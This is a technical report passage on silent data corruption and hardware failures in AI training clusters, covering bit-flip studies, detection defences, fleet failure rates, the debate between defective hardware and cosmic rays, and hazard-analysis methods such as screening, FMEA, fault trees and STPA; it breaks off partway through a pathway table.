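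Altenbernd and colleagues flipped bits in the inputs to matrix multiplications while training models with 60 million to 1.3 billion parameters. Only flips in exponent bits measurably affected the loss, and errors in the backward pass did much more harm than errors in the forward pass. The researchers then repeated one harmful flip at different rates while training the smallest model for 1,000 steps. The model could recover if it had enough clean steps between errors. The final loss was 4.30 both without errors and with an error in one step out of 1,000. It was 4.33 with an error in one step out of 100, 4.77 with one in 10, and 7.38 with an error at every step.

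Errors in the forward pass can cause lasting damage, because the backward pass uses the intermediate results and an error in one can produce wrong gradients. *LLM-PRISM* nevertheless treats forward-pass errors as short-lived, on the grounds that the software uses an intermediate result once and discards it, whereas a wrong weight gradient goes directly into the parameters.

Xia and colleagues found that this happens particularly with attention's queries and keys. In two small models, they corrupted 100,000 numbers at a time in 1% of the training steps. Errors in values and feed-forward layers caused large jumps in the loss that mostly faded. Errors in queries and keys barely changed the loss at first but left the largest difference at the end. Softmax hides the size of such an error, but the model still learns from the wrong parts of the text. The runs lasted only 800 to 950 steps, so the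 damage might fade in longer training.

*Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) reports that models trained on faulty machines had nearly the same loss as models trained on healthy ones, but their weights drifted towards a different solution. That solution may be just as good, because many sets of weights can fit the training text about equally well. *Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption with Different Training Characteristics* finds that the harm depends strongly on how stable the training was before the errors.

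*SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes 23 defective GPUs from the clusters of ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. In one case, engineers started ten training runs from the same checkpoint. At least six had loss spikes at different steps, whereas a software bug would usually recur at the same step. In another case, an error in assigning tokens to different parts of a model made the program crash later, at a correct line of code. Engineers can spend weeks looking for a software bug in such cases.

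### Realistic error patterns

Most of these studies chose the faulty bits at random, but real GPU defects behave differently. In *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026) simulated a data-centre GPU down to its logic gates. They fixed one point in the circuit permanently at 0 or 1, ran one of 63 small test programs, and compared the output with the correct result. In three million simulator hours, they collected about 25,000 silent errors that together produced 600 million wrong values.

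About 51% of the wrong values were zeros, 48% were other ordinary numbers, and 1% were infinities or NaN. Fewer than 40% of the nonzero ordinary numbers had just one wrong bit. Exponent bits were wrong less often than fraction bits. The wrong values appeared at regular intervals in memory, such as every 8th or 16th position, because GPUs process data in parallel groups that share circuits. A fault in the control logic often corrupted 20 to 75% of the output of one of the GPU's processing units.

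Studies that assume independent single flips therefore misrepresent such defects. They flip the top exponent bit too often, which exaggerates the harm from a typical wrong number. They also leave out zeros and large groups of related errors, so they may understate the harm from a typical defect. It isn't clear which bias is larger.

The simulation is also limited to permanent defects. It doesn't cover particle strikes, and single bit flips remain a good model for many strikes on memory. The high share of zeros arose partly because the output memory contained zeros at the start. In a real job, a calculation that never runs might leave old data there instead.

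| Study | Models | Errors injected | Trials | Outcomes recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Phi, DeepSeek, Gemma | One flip, or two in the same weight | 10 per question and setting | Accuracy on 13 tasks |
| Chai and colleagues | GPT2, Llama 3.2, Qwen3 | One to eight independent flips | 4,000 runs per model in the main test | Masked, silent, crash |
| Wen and colleagues | DeepSeek, Qwen and Llama models | Many independent flips in weights | 10 per setting | Accuracy, four types of bad answer |
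| Altenbernd and colleagues | Three LLaMA models, in training | One bit position, flipped repeatedly | 21 unprotected runs of 10,000 steps, plus shorter tests | Loss, NaN, drift in the weights |
| Xia and colleagues | SmolLM2, NanoChat, Llama 3.2, Qwen3, in training | Four flips in each of 10 to 100,000 numbers | 813 injections per run when testing defences | Largest and final change in loss |
| *LLM-PRISM* | Language models, in training | Patterns from simulated GPU defects | 7,664 runs | Loss spikes, NaN, divergence |

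*LLM-PRISM*, by researchers at NVIDIA and two universities, comes closest to combining realistic errors with full training runs. The researchers collected more than 6,000 error patterns from a simulation of the H100 GPU's design. For example, one defect corrupted small square patches of a matrix, and another corrupted a whole row. They reproduced such patterns during training, with only one defect in each run. The models withstood infrequent errors, but faults in some circuits, and the use of some number formats, could make training diverge even at moderate error rates.

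### Range checks and gradient scaling

The defence that needs the least computation is checking whether numbers are plausible. Many training programs stop when they find an infinity or a NaN. This check misses most errors if only 1% of wrong values take those forms, although some of the others may become infinities later in the calculation. When Xia and colleagues corrupted ten numbers at a time, a model with only this check ended with the same raised loss as an unprotected one.

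A tighter check can compare the replicas, which have identical weights and should therefore behave similarly. Xia and colleagues measure how much the vectors grow in each block and look for a replica that differs from the others. When ten numbers were corrupted, this check caught 17 of 48 errors in one model and 7 of 48 in another.

Their most effective measure against these smaller errors was to multiply all gradients by 2¹⁵ during the backward pass and divide them by 2¹⁵ before updating the weights. For example, a gradient of 2⁻²⁰, about a millionth, has a 0 in exponent bit 4, so flipping that bit makes it 65,536 times larger. After scaling, the same bit is 1, and flipping it makes the gradient 65,536 times smaller, which hardly matters.

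Corrupting 100,000 numbers at a time made unprotected training diverge. With all the researchers' defences in place, the final loss stayed within 0.001 of an error-free run's, even at this level of corruption. The defences slowed training by 1.7% in one model and 6.8% in the other. The researchers injected errors in nearly every training step, far more often than real hardware is likely to produce them.

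### Checksums on matrix products

Matrix multiplication makes up most of the work in a language model, and a checksum can verify it without repeating it. For example:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&50\end{pmatrix}$$

The columns of the first matrix add up to 4 and 6. Multiplying (4, 6) by the second matrix gives (62, 72), which must equal the column sums of the two matrices' product. If an error turns the 50 in the product into 54, the second column adds up to 76 instead of 72. A similar check on the rows shows which row is wrong, so the software can locate the error and correct it.

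Checksums don't work for softmax and other non-linear steps, and they can't detect a weight that was already wrong, because both sides of the comparison use it. Altenbernd and colleagues note that checksums mostly failed to catch errors on the faulty machines in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, which suggests that those errors arose outside the matrix circuits. Zheng and colleagues likewise find that circuits for complex mathematical functions fail more often than matrix circuits.

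Checking every product also takes time, so Huang and colleagues checked only the layers where errors did the most harm. The checks covered about 31% of the matrix work and prevented 80 to 90% of the loss in accuracy.

### Repeated computation and checkpoints

Repeating a calculation can catch errors of any kind, but repeating everything roughly doubles the computation. Huang and colleagues repeat only the first token of an answer and start again if the two versions differ. This caught 82% of the errors that would have reduced accuracy, and it delayed the first token by 3.4%. *SpareTrain*, by Park, Kim and colleagues, uses repetition that is already part of training. To save memory, many training programs discard intermediate results and recalculate them in the backward pass, so the software can compare the two versions with little extra computation.

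Another option is to repeat a step only when something looks wrong. Altenbernd and colleagues recompute the latest step when the size of the weight updates suddenly jumps. This brought the loss back to its error-free level and slowed training by about 1%. But they switched off the fault during the repeat, whereas a GPU with a permanent defect might produce the same error again.

Zheng and colleagues get around this by giving two replicas the same data and comparing their results bit by bit. The replicas have to add numbers in the same order, or rounding alone would make their results differ. The comparison uses the model and data that triggered the original problem, which matters because standard stress tests missed more than 60% of ByteDance's defective GPUs. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, by Lei, Zheng and colleagues, describes another system, AEGIS, that checks for silent errors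 while training continues.

If an error has entered the weights, operators can return to a checkpoint saved before the error. The example cluster saves checkpoints hourly, so an error that nobody notices for three hours is also in the latest three checkpoints, and operators need to keep older ones.

### Random and chosen flips

An attacker who can choose which bits to flip can do far more damage than random errors. Yan, Shi and colleagues (2019), in *When Single Event Upset Meets Deep Neural Networks*, searched for the worst single flip in older image-recognition networks. In ResNet-56, the worst exponent flip cut accuracy by 70 percentage points, to about 1%, which is no better than guessing among its 100 categories. The worst sign flip cut accuracy by 28 points, and the worst fraction flip by less than half a point. These networks used 32-bit numbers with 23 fraction bits, so 72% of random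 flips would hit a bit that hardly matters, while an attacker would avoid those bits.

A model that withstands thousands of random bit flips may still be vulnerable to a few chosen ones. Designers can protect the most damaging bits first. For sign flips in ResNet-56, Yan and colleagues reduced the worst loss from 28 points to 0.27 with an error-correcting code that added an average of 0.24 bits per parameter. However, they assumed that only one bit would flip.

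## How many failures in AI clusters come from the environment?

Operators attribute very few failures in AI clusters to the environment. In two large training runs at Meta, at most about 2% of interruptions had a recorded cause related to heat, cooling or power supplies. Neither run's list of causes has a category for weather, grid faults or radiation. The true share is probably higher, because operators usually record which component failed but seldom why.

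### Failure rates in recent fleets

The newest report, *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026), describes Meta's fleet of AMD MI350X accelerators. The rate of training failures there more than halved from its peak as engineers dealt with memory faults and silent data corruption, though the report gives no absolute rate. *SIGMA* (2025) reports a similar improvement on about 2,000 accelerators of a new type, whose availability rose from 86.3% to 98.3% between March and August 2025 as operators automated fault detection and recovery. This engineering work would probably have helped less if outside events had caused most of the failures.

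*From Detection to Recovery* (2026) counts 17 failures in 55 days on 504 GPUs. That is 665,280 GPU-hours, so the rate is about 26 failures per million GPU-hours (26,000 FIT). With so few failures, the long-run rate could plausibly be between 15 and 41 per million GPU-hours.

Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026) describe a much larger sample in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*. A recurring training job at Meta on about 32,000 GPUs had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day. If each server holds eight GPUs, that is about 12 interruptions per million GPU-hours, or one every 50 minutes on a cluster of 100,000 GPUs. But they also say that a cluster of that size fails every 18 minutes, which implies 33 failures per million GPU-hours. Larger clusters may fail more often per GPU, or the two figures may count different events.

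Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, studied Delta, a University of Illinois system with 1,168 GPUs, over 855 days. Its 848 NVIDIA Ampere GPUs logged 63,253 errors, or about 3,600 per million GPU-hours. Most were memory errors that the hardware failed to contain, and a single GPU produced 99% of those. A raw error count can therefore reflect one broken chip more than the condition of the fleet. The Ampere GPUs had only 32 double-bit memory errors.

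The best-known figures are older ones from *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), which reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training Meta's largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 GPUs.

| Source | Accelerators | Period | Events | Rate per million accelerator-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *From Detection to Recovery* | 504 | 55 days | 17 failures | 26 |
| Salpekar and colleagues | About 32,000 | About 10 weeks, inferred from the rate | 678 interruptions | 12 |
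| Cui and colleagues | 848 | 855 days | 32 double-bit memory errors | 1.8 |
| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | 16,384 | 54 days | 419 interruptions | 20 |

These conversions assume that every accelerator was in use for the whole period and that failures increase in proportion to the number of accelerators. The second assumption is wrong for events that affect many accelerators at once. For example, a failed power feed interrupts a job once, whether the job uses 1,000 accelerators or 10,000.

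Wan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance*, list about 45,800 failures across 778,135 training jobs over three months. They don't give the GPU-hours needed to calculate a failure rate, and they sort the failures by symptom. The largest group, with almost 20,000 failures, is "CUDA error", an error reported by NVIDIA's GPU software that can have many causes.

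### Recorded causes at Meta

The two Meta runs have the most detailed lists of causes. The table shows selected categories.

| Recorded cause | Llama 3 run | 32,000-GPU run |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty GPU | 148 | 50 |
| High-bandwidth memory | 72 | 155 |
| Devices on the server's internal bus | Not listed | 122 |
| Software bug | 54 | 48 |
| Network switch or cable | 35 | 36 |
| Silent data corruption | 6 | 37, including other numerical errors |
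| GPU thermal interface or sensor | 6 | 1 |
| Power supply | 3 | Not listed |
| System cooling | Not listed | 2 |
| All unexpected interruptions | 419 | 678 |

Heat, cooling and power supplies account for 9 of the 419 interruptions in the first run and 3 of the 678 in the second. Even these may not have been caused by the environment. For example, a thermal interface, the layer of material between a chip and its cooler, can fail in a cool room.

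Interruptions caused by faulty GPUs fell from about 7 to 0.9 per million GPU-hours. Salpekar and colleagues attribute the drop to work on specific failure modes and the quick removal of malfunctioning GPUs. This again suggests that the original problem was mostly bad hardware.

Two later papers, by Wan et al. and Zheng et al., misquote the Llama 3 figures by saying that hardware failures occurred every 2.78 hours. That figure is 54 days divided by all 466 interruptions, including 47 planned ones and others caused by software bugs. Meta attributed about 78% of the unexpected interruptions to confirmed or suspected hardware problems, which is roughly one every four hours.

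The clearest environmental effect in the Llama 3 run was that training speed varied by 1 to 2% with the time of day. Higher midday temperatures affected how the GPUs adjusted their voltage and clock speed. On 16,384 GPUs, that is like losing 160 to 330 of them at the hottest time of day. The run's list of interruptions doesn't include this effect because the job kept running.

Delta's GPU error log also omits the system's most obvious environmental failure, a system-wide outage that began when a tornado caused power fluctuations. Of Delta's seven other system-wide outages, networks caused three, file systems two and maintenance two. None of the eight came from a GPU error. The environment accounted for one in eight system-wide outages but a negligible share of GPU errors, so its share of failures depends on which failures are counted. One outage is too few to estimate a rate.

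### Why a particle strike is hard to prove

A particle strike that causes a soft error leaves no damage, so the chip works normally when an engineer tests it. The engineer can try to rule out every other cause, but similar symptoms often have different causes. In one month of ByteDance's large jobs, Wan and colleagues traced 41 of 62 illegal memory accesses to the users' code and the other 21 to the infrastructure.

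Ruling out a hardware defect is even harder. Some of the defective GPUs that Zheng and colleagues examined gave a wrong result on every replay of the job that had exposed the problem, but others did so as rarely as once in 100 million replays. The GPUs' temperatures, clock speeds and error-correction counts looked normal. A chip with such a rare fault would pass almost any test, so it would be hard to distinguish from a healthy chip that a neutron had hit once.

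A chip that silently miscalculates twice in a year is almost certainly defective. At the rate that Google's proton-beam test implies for New York, radiation would cause two silent errors in the same chip within a year only about once every 20 to 45 years, even in a fleet of 100,000 chips. A single error could come from either a defect or radiation.

The pattern of wrong bits is of limited help in telling a defect from a particle strike, because either can flip a single bit. Tung and colleagues found that single-bit flips were in the minority when they simulated GPU defects, but they cite a share of 72 to 98% in ordinary processors.

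A comparison between altitudes avoids the need to explain each error. Defects should cause about as many errors in the mountains as at sea level, whereas errors from neutrons should rise with the neutron flux:

$$\text{error rate} = D + s\,\Phi$$

Here D is the rate from defects, Φ is the neutron flux and s is the chip's sensitivity. Measurements at two altitudes are enough to solve for D and s. For example, suppose identical fleets have 100 errors in New York and 155 in Los Alamos, where the flux is about 6.5 times as high. The additional flux in Los Alamos is 5.5 times New York's and causes the extra 55 errors, so neutrons cause 10 of the errors in New York and 65 in Los Alamos. The chips have to run at the same temperature at both sites, because thin mountain air cools less effectively and extra heat could make defects more active, which could be mistaken for an effect of radiation.

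Engineers can also use a beam test to predict the rate of radiation-induced errors and compare it with the observed rate. Researchers used this method to explain the Cray-1's errors decades after they occurred. The comparison works only if both rates are for the same kind of error, and a match is weak evidence that radiation was the cause if defects could produce a similar rate.

### Defective hardware or cosmic rays?

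Elder argues that a bit flip in a computer's memory most likely comes from faulty hardware or from how the computer was used. His examples include overheating, poor contacts and incorrect memory settings. He imagines a series of "error regimes", each with ten times fewer errors than the one before. Better design and operation move a computer through these regimes until radiation is the only remaining cause of errors. He offers no measurements of his own, but large fleets of computers provide good evidence for the first part of his argument.

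Errors cluster on a few machines, whereas random particle strikes would spread them out. The 37 interruptions that Salpekar and colleagues list under silent corruption and other numerical errors came from seven servers, so at least 31 occurred on servers with more than one. Delta's double-bit memory errors occurred mostly during its testing phase and affected six of its 848 Ampere GPUs. Random strikes would nearly all have hit different GPUs.

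Memory error rates also vary far more than neutron exposure. *RangeGuard* (2026) cites a two-year Huawei study of 15,000 accelerators that found an average of 35 errors per device per month in high-bandwidth memory, or about 48,000 per million device-hours. In ByteDance's ordinary server memory, the rate was 0.07 per device per month. *RangeGuard* notes that a permanent fault can produce more errors in memory with higher bandwidth, so repeated errors from the same faults may account for part of this 500-fold gap.

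Ageing also contributes. In Zheng and colleagues' sample, only 25% of the silent-corruption cases appeared in tests before deployment, and 40% appeared about a year after it. The GPUs' maker suspects that heavy use gradually changes the electrical resistance of their circuits. Mitra and colleagues find that about 5,000 chips per million at Google have defects that factory tests missed, compared with the industry's expected 100 to 500. In their data, between 318 and 1,857 chips per million silently corrupted results, depending on which of 11 computing platforms they came from, and newer generations showed no clear improvement.

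But these studies don't show that radiation errors are rare, only that defects are common, which their methods were almost bound to find. ByteDance confirms that a suspect GPU is faulty by replaying the job until the error recurs, but an error from a particle strike will not recur. Google measured its rate of wrong outputs on chips it already knew were defective. Meta says it runs one set of tests across its whole fleet every 45 to 60 days, which can find a lasting defect but not a particle strike that spoiled a single calculation earlier.

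The main evidence that radiation sets a minimum error rate comes from physics and beam tests. Even a perfectly made chip would have the neutron-induced errors measured in a beam. For a chip like Google's at New York's neutron flux, the rate is about 0.1 silent errors and 0.04 uncorrectable memory errors per million hours. The table applies these rates to Meta's two runs.

| | Llama 3 run | 32,000-GPU run |
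|---|---|---|
| GPU-hours | 21 million | 57 million |
| Silent errors expected from radiation | About 2 | 4 to 7 |
| Interruptions blamed on silent corruption | 6 | 37, including other numerical errors |
| Uncorrectable memory errors expected from radiation | About 1 | About 2 |
| Interruptions blamed on high-bandwidth memory | 72 | 155 |

Radiation would therefore explain only 1 or 2% of the memory interruptions. The comparison is less clear for silent errors, because most have no visible effect on training and would not have interrupted it. These estimates also assume that Meta's NVIDIA GPUs are as sensitive to radiation as Google's chip, an assumption that could easily be off by several times.

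The earlier rough estimates for Google's accelerators imply that radiation would cause about a tenth of all silent errors if nobody removed the defective chips. If an operator found and removed nine in ten of those chips, radiation and defects would cause about equal numbers of errors. Elder's claim that most errors come from hardware is therefore probably right for most fleets today, but it could become wrong in a very well-maintained fleet, even though the number of radiation errors would be the same.

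### What the failure logs leave out

Publishing the existing logs in full would not settle the dispute. Delta does not log single-bit memory errors, because the hardware corrects them, yet a particle strike on memory would most often cause this kind of error. Silent errors that never disturb a job go undetected, so they are not logged either. Published failure tables also rarely include the temperature, supply voltage or altitude of the machine that failed.

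Logs may record some environmental effects as other kinds of faults. Cui and colleagues explain that a GPU often loses contact with its server because a connection is loose or has been damaged by repeated heating and cooling. The log records only that the GPU "has fallen off the bus", which happened 31 times. In the 32,000-GPU run, 145 interruptions, or 21%, were recorded as communication timeouts, kernel faults, system reboots or unknown. Brief voltage dips could have caused some of these without being identified in the labels.

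The most useful new evidence would be an error rate for healthy chips. Google has already added detailed checks to thousands of training jobs, covering 1% of their running time. At that coverage, the checks would find only about one radiation error a year among 100,000 healthy chips, so an operator would have to check far more of the work. If an operator checked all the work on 100,000 chips at each of two altitudes, it could get error counts like the 100 and 155 in the example above in about six weeks. Analysts would need to count affected chips as well as errors, since one chip as bad as Delta's worst would add enough errors to hide the difference between the altitudes.

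## How do engineers list environmental hazards and find where they enter?

Engineers usually take a published list of hazards and discard those that cannot matter at a given site. They also go through the system's components and consider what could disturb each one. Using both methods, they find most known hazards, but they cannot prove that the list is complete.

### Hazard lists, environmental classes and soft-error tests

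Nuclear safety specialists have compiled some of the longest lists of external hazards, which are events that start outside a facility and can damage it or its supplies. In *Hazards and hazard combinations relevant for the safety of nuclear power plants*, Decker, Brinkman and Raimond (2017) describe a European list of 73 natural hazards, from earthquakes to swarms of jellyfish, and 24 man-made ones. They also identify 577 links between hazards. Some hazards cause others, as when high wind raises a storm surge, and some share a cause, as when one cold front brings lightning, heavy rain and hail.

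The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for electricity companies, publishes a shorter list, the *Canonical External Hazard Taxonomy*. It has 45 single hazards, each with a permanent code so that documents written years apart can refer to the same hazard. EPRI's *Hazard Catalog* adds typical effects on a plant. Lightning, for example, can damage transformers and send surges into control circuits.

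The lists differ in length partly because they group hazards differently. EPRI has one entry for all volcanic activity, for example, while the European list has two. But EPRI's taxonomy has no entry for meteorites or cosmic-ray particles. It also treats grid failures inconsistently, excluding loss of grid power on the grounds that it is a result of hazards, then including it in an entry for grid disturbances.

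Environmental classes describe the conditions that equipment must withstand in ordinary service, so that a buyer and a manufacturer can agree on a product. The International Electrotechnical Commission's standard 60721-3-3 (IEC, 2019) covers equipment installed permanently in places sheltered from the weather. It sorts conditions into climatic, biological, chemical and mechanical groups, with levels of severity. The 2019 edition replaced all the earlier climate classes. The standard excludes ionising radiation and the microclimate inside a product, so a server hall at 25°C can meet its class while a chip in one of the servers runs at 75°C.

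Two other widely used standards describe laboratory tests. The US military's MIL-STD-810 covers heat, humidity, salt fog, dust, vibration and shock, and engineers are expected to adapt its tests to the conditions the equipment will face during its life. DO-160, for aircraft equipment, also covers power-supply disturbances, radio interference and lightning. Neither standard has a test for neutrons. A pass shows that a sample survived the test conditions for the length of the test.

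Chip makers test for neutrons separately. JEDEC, the semiconductor industry's standards body, sets out how to test chips for soft errors on the ground and report the results in *Measurement and Reporting of Alpha Particle and Terrestrial Cosmic Ray-Induced Soft Errors* (2006). The New York neutron flux that engineers use as a reference comes from this family of standards. Besides the beam tests described earlier, engineers can run many chips at the natural flux and wait for errors. JEDEC's *Test Method for Beam Accelerated Soft Error Rate* (2021) covers both fast and slow neutrons. According to JEDEC, beam results cannot predict errors from alpha particles, which need their own test. IEC (2016) also has a neutron-beam test. These tests measure how often a chip goes wrong, but they don't show what a wrong bit then does to a neural network.

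### Screening a list for one site

A long list is useful only if engineers can shorten it. In *Screening of External Hazards in Belgium*, Golovchuk and Van Opstal (2018) screened the 97 hazards for Belgium's two nuclear power stations, Tihange on a river and Doel on a tidal estuary. They could drop a hazard if it met any one of several criteria. The table shows some of the entries.

| Entry | Outcome | Reason |
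|---|---|---|
| Nearby volcano (N68) | Dropped | Distance: the closest volcanic field is about 125 km from Tihange |
| Extreme cooling-water temperature (N28) | Dropped | Slow onset: staff have time to respond |
| Hail (N36) | Dropped | Severity: the buildings already withstand worse impacts |
| Natural radiation (N71) | Dropped | It cannot start a reactor accident |
| Satellite crash (M17) | Dropped | Frequency: under 2 in a billion per year |
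| Electromagnetic interference (M21) | Merged | Covered by "loss of grid power" |
| Earthquake shaking | Kept | No criterion applies |

Besides earthquakes, the engineers kept external flooding, loss of grid power and loss of the plant's main cooling water. The last two are broad groups into which they merged many separate entries. US reactor owners are more cautious about merging hazards. The Nuclear Energy Agency's *Examination of Approaches for Screening External Hazards for Nuclear Power Plants* (2019) notes that recent US applications have not relied on merging alone to drop a hazard.

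The numerical limits vary. The Belgian study drops hazards that occur less often than once in a million years, or once in ten million if a slightly stronger event could do far more damage. *External Hazards* (2023), from Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), uses once in ten million years for discrete events such as aircraft crashes. The Nuclear Energy Agency found that many documents give such limits without explaining them, and that very few account for uncertainty.

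Estimates of how often a hazard occurs can be very uncertain, as two for meteorites show. Golovchuk and Van Opstal's figures for objects at least 100 metres across imply about one damaging strike on a site in a billion years. In *Screening of Other External Hazards in Generation III+ and Generation IV*, Fiely, Gaussa and colleagues (2026) estimated about one in 16 million years. Half of their total came from objects 25 to 50 metres across, which Golovchuk and Van Opstal left out.

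Whether a hazard passes also depends on the limit engineers use. The usual US limit is one core-damage accident from that hazard in a million years, but US guidance tightens it for reactors whose other risks are low. For the newest designs, Fiely and colleagues put the limit at one in 100 million years. They estimate that a solar storm stronger than the one in March 1989 occurs about every 50 years, and that each such storm has about a one-in-a-million chance of causing core damage in one of these reactors. That works out to about one accident in 50 million years, which is too frequent to pass. Fiely and colleagues work for Westinghouse, which sells such reactors, and they want the rule relaxed. But they are right that the present rule requires the most analysis for the safest plants.

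These limits apply to reactor accidents, so an AI operator would have to decide for itself which losses matter, such as a destroyed model or an unnoticed wrong result, and how often it can accept each one.

### Neutrinos and earthquakes under the same criteria

Neutrinos reach every site, so they can't be excluded by distance, but they cause errors rarely enough to be excluded by frequency. By the earlier estimate, atmospheric neutrinos would cause one silent error in about 60 million years in a fleet of 100,000 chips like Google's, which is well below both the Belgian and the British limits.

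A stronger reason to leave neutrinos off the list is that they do the same kind of harm as neutrons, only far less often, so any defence that protects against neutrons also protects against neutrinos. This would still be true if the estimate of their frequency were wrong by a factor of a thousand.

Neutrons stay on the list for a large AI cluster. Golovchuk and Van Opstal dropped natural radiation because they were asking whether radiation from the surroundings could start a reactor accident, but an operator of 100,000 accelerators is concerned with silent errors, which neutrons would cause every few days. Nuclear regulators have also begun to take particles more seriously. ONR's *Annex 5 Other External Hazards* (2023) warns that solar particle storms can upset control electronics. For storms expected once in 1,000 to 10,000 years, ONR concludes that the hazard "cannot be ignored", although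 it concedes that the estimates of neutron flux rest on very little data.

Earthquakes are much harder to drop from the list, because they come without useful warning and few other hazards shake every rack, pipe and cable at once. The hypothetical data centre described earlier would fail in an earthquake about once in 400 years, which is 2,500 times the Belgian frequency limit. Even in Belgium, where strong earthquakes are rare, Golovchuk and Van Opstal could rule out a fault breaking the surface at either site, but not shaking.

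A frequency limit also doesn't suit earthquakes well, because weak ones are common and strong ones are rare. Regulators therefore fix the frequency and estimate how strong the shaking would be. ONR expects a high-hazard nuclear site to withstand a cautious estimate of the shaking that has a one-in-10,000 chance of being exceeded each year. On the hypothetical site's hazard curve, that is somewhat above 0.8 g, a level at which the data centre would fail more than nine times in ten. A data centre may not need as much protection as a reactor, but its owner should know how much less it has.

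### Failure modes and fault trees

Screening produces a list of hazards but does not identify the components they would affect. Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) starts from the components. Engineers list every part, the ways it can fail, the effects of each failure, and how it could be detected. Many teams also score each failure's severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection from 1 to 10 and multiply the scores to set priorities.

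In the example cluster, the coolant pump might stop or run slowly. A stopped pump could score 8 for severity, 3 for likelihood and 2 for detection, which multiply to 48. A slow pump could score 4, 4 and 6, which multiply to 96. The slow pump gets priority because its effects are hard to spot. The GPUs run hotter, and chips with hidden defects may start to miscalculate. These products are only a rough guide, since a severity of 8 is not literally twice as bad as a severity of 4.

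Engineers using FMEA usually consider one failure at a time, so they tend to miss combinations of failures and single events that disturb several parts at once. The method also depends on engineers knowing how each part can fail. If they assume a GPU is either working or broken, their analysis would leave out silent data corruption.

To build a fault tree, engineers instead start with an unwanted event and work backwards through its possible causes. They join causes with an OR gate if any one of them is enough and with an AND gate if all of them must occur together. For the example cluster, the unwanted event might be that all four replicas lose power, which happens if the substation fails or if feeds A and B both fail.

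Suppose the substation is out of service 0.01% of the time and each feed 0.1% of the time, independently of the other. The proportion of time without power is then approximately

$$p_S + p_A\,p_B = 10^{-4} + 10^{-3}\times10^{-3} \approx 1.01\times10^{-4}$$

That is about 53 minutes a year, nearly all of it due to the substation. An engineer who overlooked the shared substation would calculate 32 seconds. The arithmetic in a fault tree is easy, but the accuracy of the result depends on how well the engineer knows what the components have in common.

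Fault trees also suit events that either happen or don't. They are less suited to faults like a GPU giving a wrong answer once in a million runs when it is warm. They cover only the unwanted events someone thought to put at the top.

### Zonal analysis and walkdowns

Wiring diagrams and parts lists don't show which items are next to each other, so engineers use zonal analysis, a method from aircraft design. They divide a building or machine into physical zones and list everything in each, whatever its function. They then consider what each item could do to its neighbours if it leaked, burst, overheated or caught fire.

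In the example cluster, rack 3 holds both replica 4 and the only checkpoints, and coolant pipes run among them. A leak could soak both the GPUs and the storage, even though a diagram of the training software would show them as separate. At the Daejeon data centre, a zonal analysis would have put the backup batteries and the servers 60 centimetres away in the same zone.

Zonal analysis tends to miss connections that cross zones, such as a shared power supply or the exchange of gradients between racks. Its results also go out of date when somebody moves equipment.

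In a walkdown, engineers inspect the site on foot and compare it with the drawings and the assumptions in their analysis. EPRI's *Methods and Tools* places walkdowns straight after screening. According to the Nuclear Energy Agency, the main US nuclear standard requires a walkdown of the plant and its surroundings to confirm the reasons for dropping a hazard.

Some hazards that inspectors find on a walkdown are temporary. ONR's example is free-standing scaffolding that could strike safety equipment during an earthquake. In a data centre, inspectors might find an unbolted rack or a cabinet pushed against a coolant hose. They can't see a weak memory cell or a buried cable, and on a dry day they may not notice that water collects beside the generator.

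### System-Theoretic Process Analysis

All these methods work best when an accident begins with something breaking. But accidents can also happen when every part works as intended, and Bloomfield and Rushby argue that engineers often miss these accidents because they draw the system's boundary too narrowly. In the July 2026 disturbance in northern Virginia, for example, the grid's protection and the data centres' backup systems all worked as intended, yet together they unbalanced the grid.

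System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) treats safety as a problem of control. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) uses it to study how people could lose control of AI systems, but engineers can apply the same steps to cooling or power. Engineers first name the losses they want to prevent and the hazardous states that could lead to them. They draw the control structure, which shows who or what gives commands and what information comes back. They then identify unsafe control actions and work out how each one could happen.

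There are four types of unsafe control action. The table illustrates them with the monitoring computer's command to halt the training job.

| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| The controller does not give a command that is needed | The coolant pump stops, but the job keeps running and overheats the GPUs |
| The controller gives a command that causes harm | A faulty thermometer triggers a halt on a healthy cluster, and the job loses its work since the last checkpoint |
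| The command comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The halt comes while the job is writing a checkpoint, which leaves the file incomplete |
| The command ends too soon or lasts too long | The halt ends before the coolant has cooled, and the GPUs overheat again |

Physical disturbances enter the analysis at the last step. The computer might fail to halt the job because damp has corroded the thermometer's connector or a power failure has switched off the computer itself. STPA is therefore good at finding which sensors and communication links are important entry elements.

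STPA tends to miss disturbances that bypass the control structure. A neutron that strikes an arithmetic unit changes no command and triggers no sensor, so engineers may leave it out of the analysis unless they already have silent errors in mind. The method also doesn't estimate how often hazards occur, so it can't show whether a corroded connector deserves more attention than a flood.

### A pathway table for the example cluster

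The results of these methods fit into one table, with a row for each physical pathway. This table covers four disturbances to the example cluster, assuming the cluster has no backup batteries.

| Source | Medium | Entry element | Fault | Detection | Consequence | Defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutron from a cosmic-ray shower | Air, roof, server case | Arithmetic unit in replica 2 | Stray charge in a circuit | None, unless the loss jumps | All four replicas get slightly wrong parameters | Checksums, comparing repeated calculations, older checkpoints |
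| Voltage sag from a short circuit on a power line | Grid, substation, both feeds | Power supply units in all three racks | Too little voltage for longer than the units can bridge | Grid meter, server logs after restart | Training stops and loses up to an hour of work | Batteries, more frequent checkpoints |
| Coolant leak from a loose joint | Coolant | Circuit boards in rack 1 | Short circuit | Leak-detection cable, falling pressure | Replicas 1 and 2 fail; the others overheat if the loop runs low | Drip trays, shut-off valves, spare GPUs |
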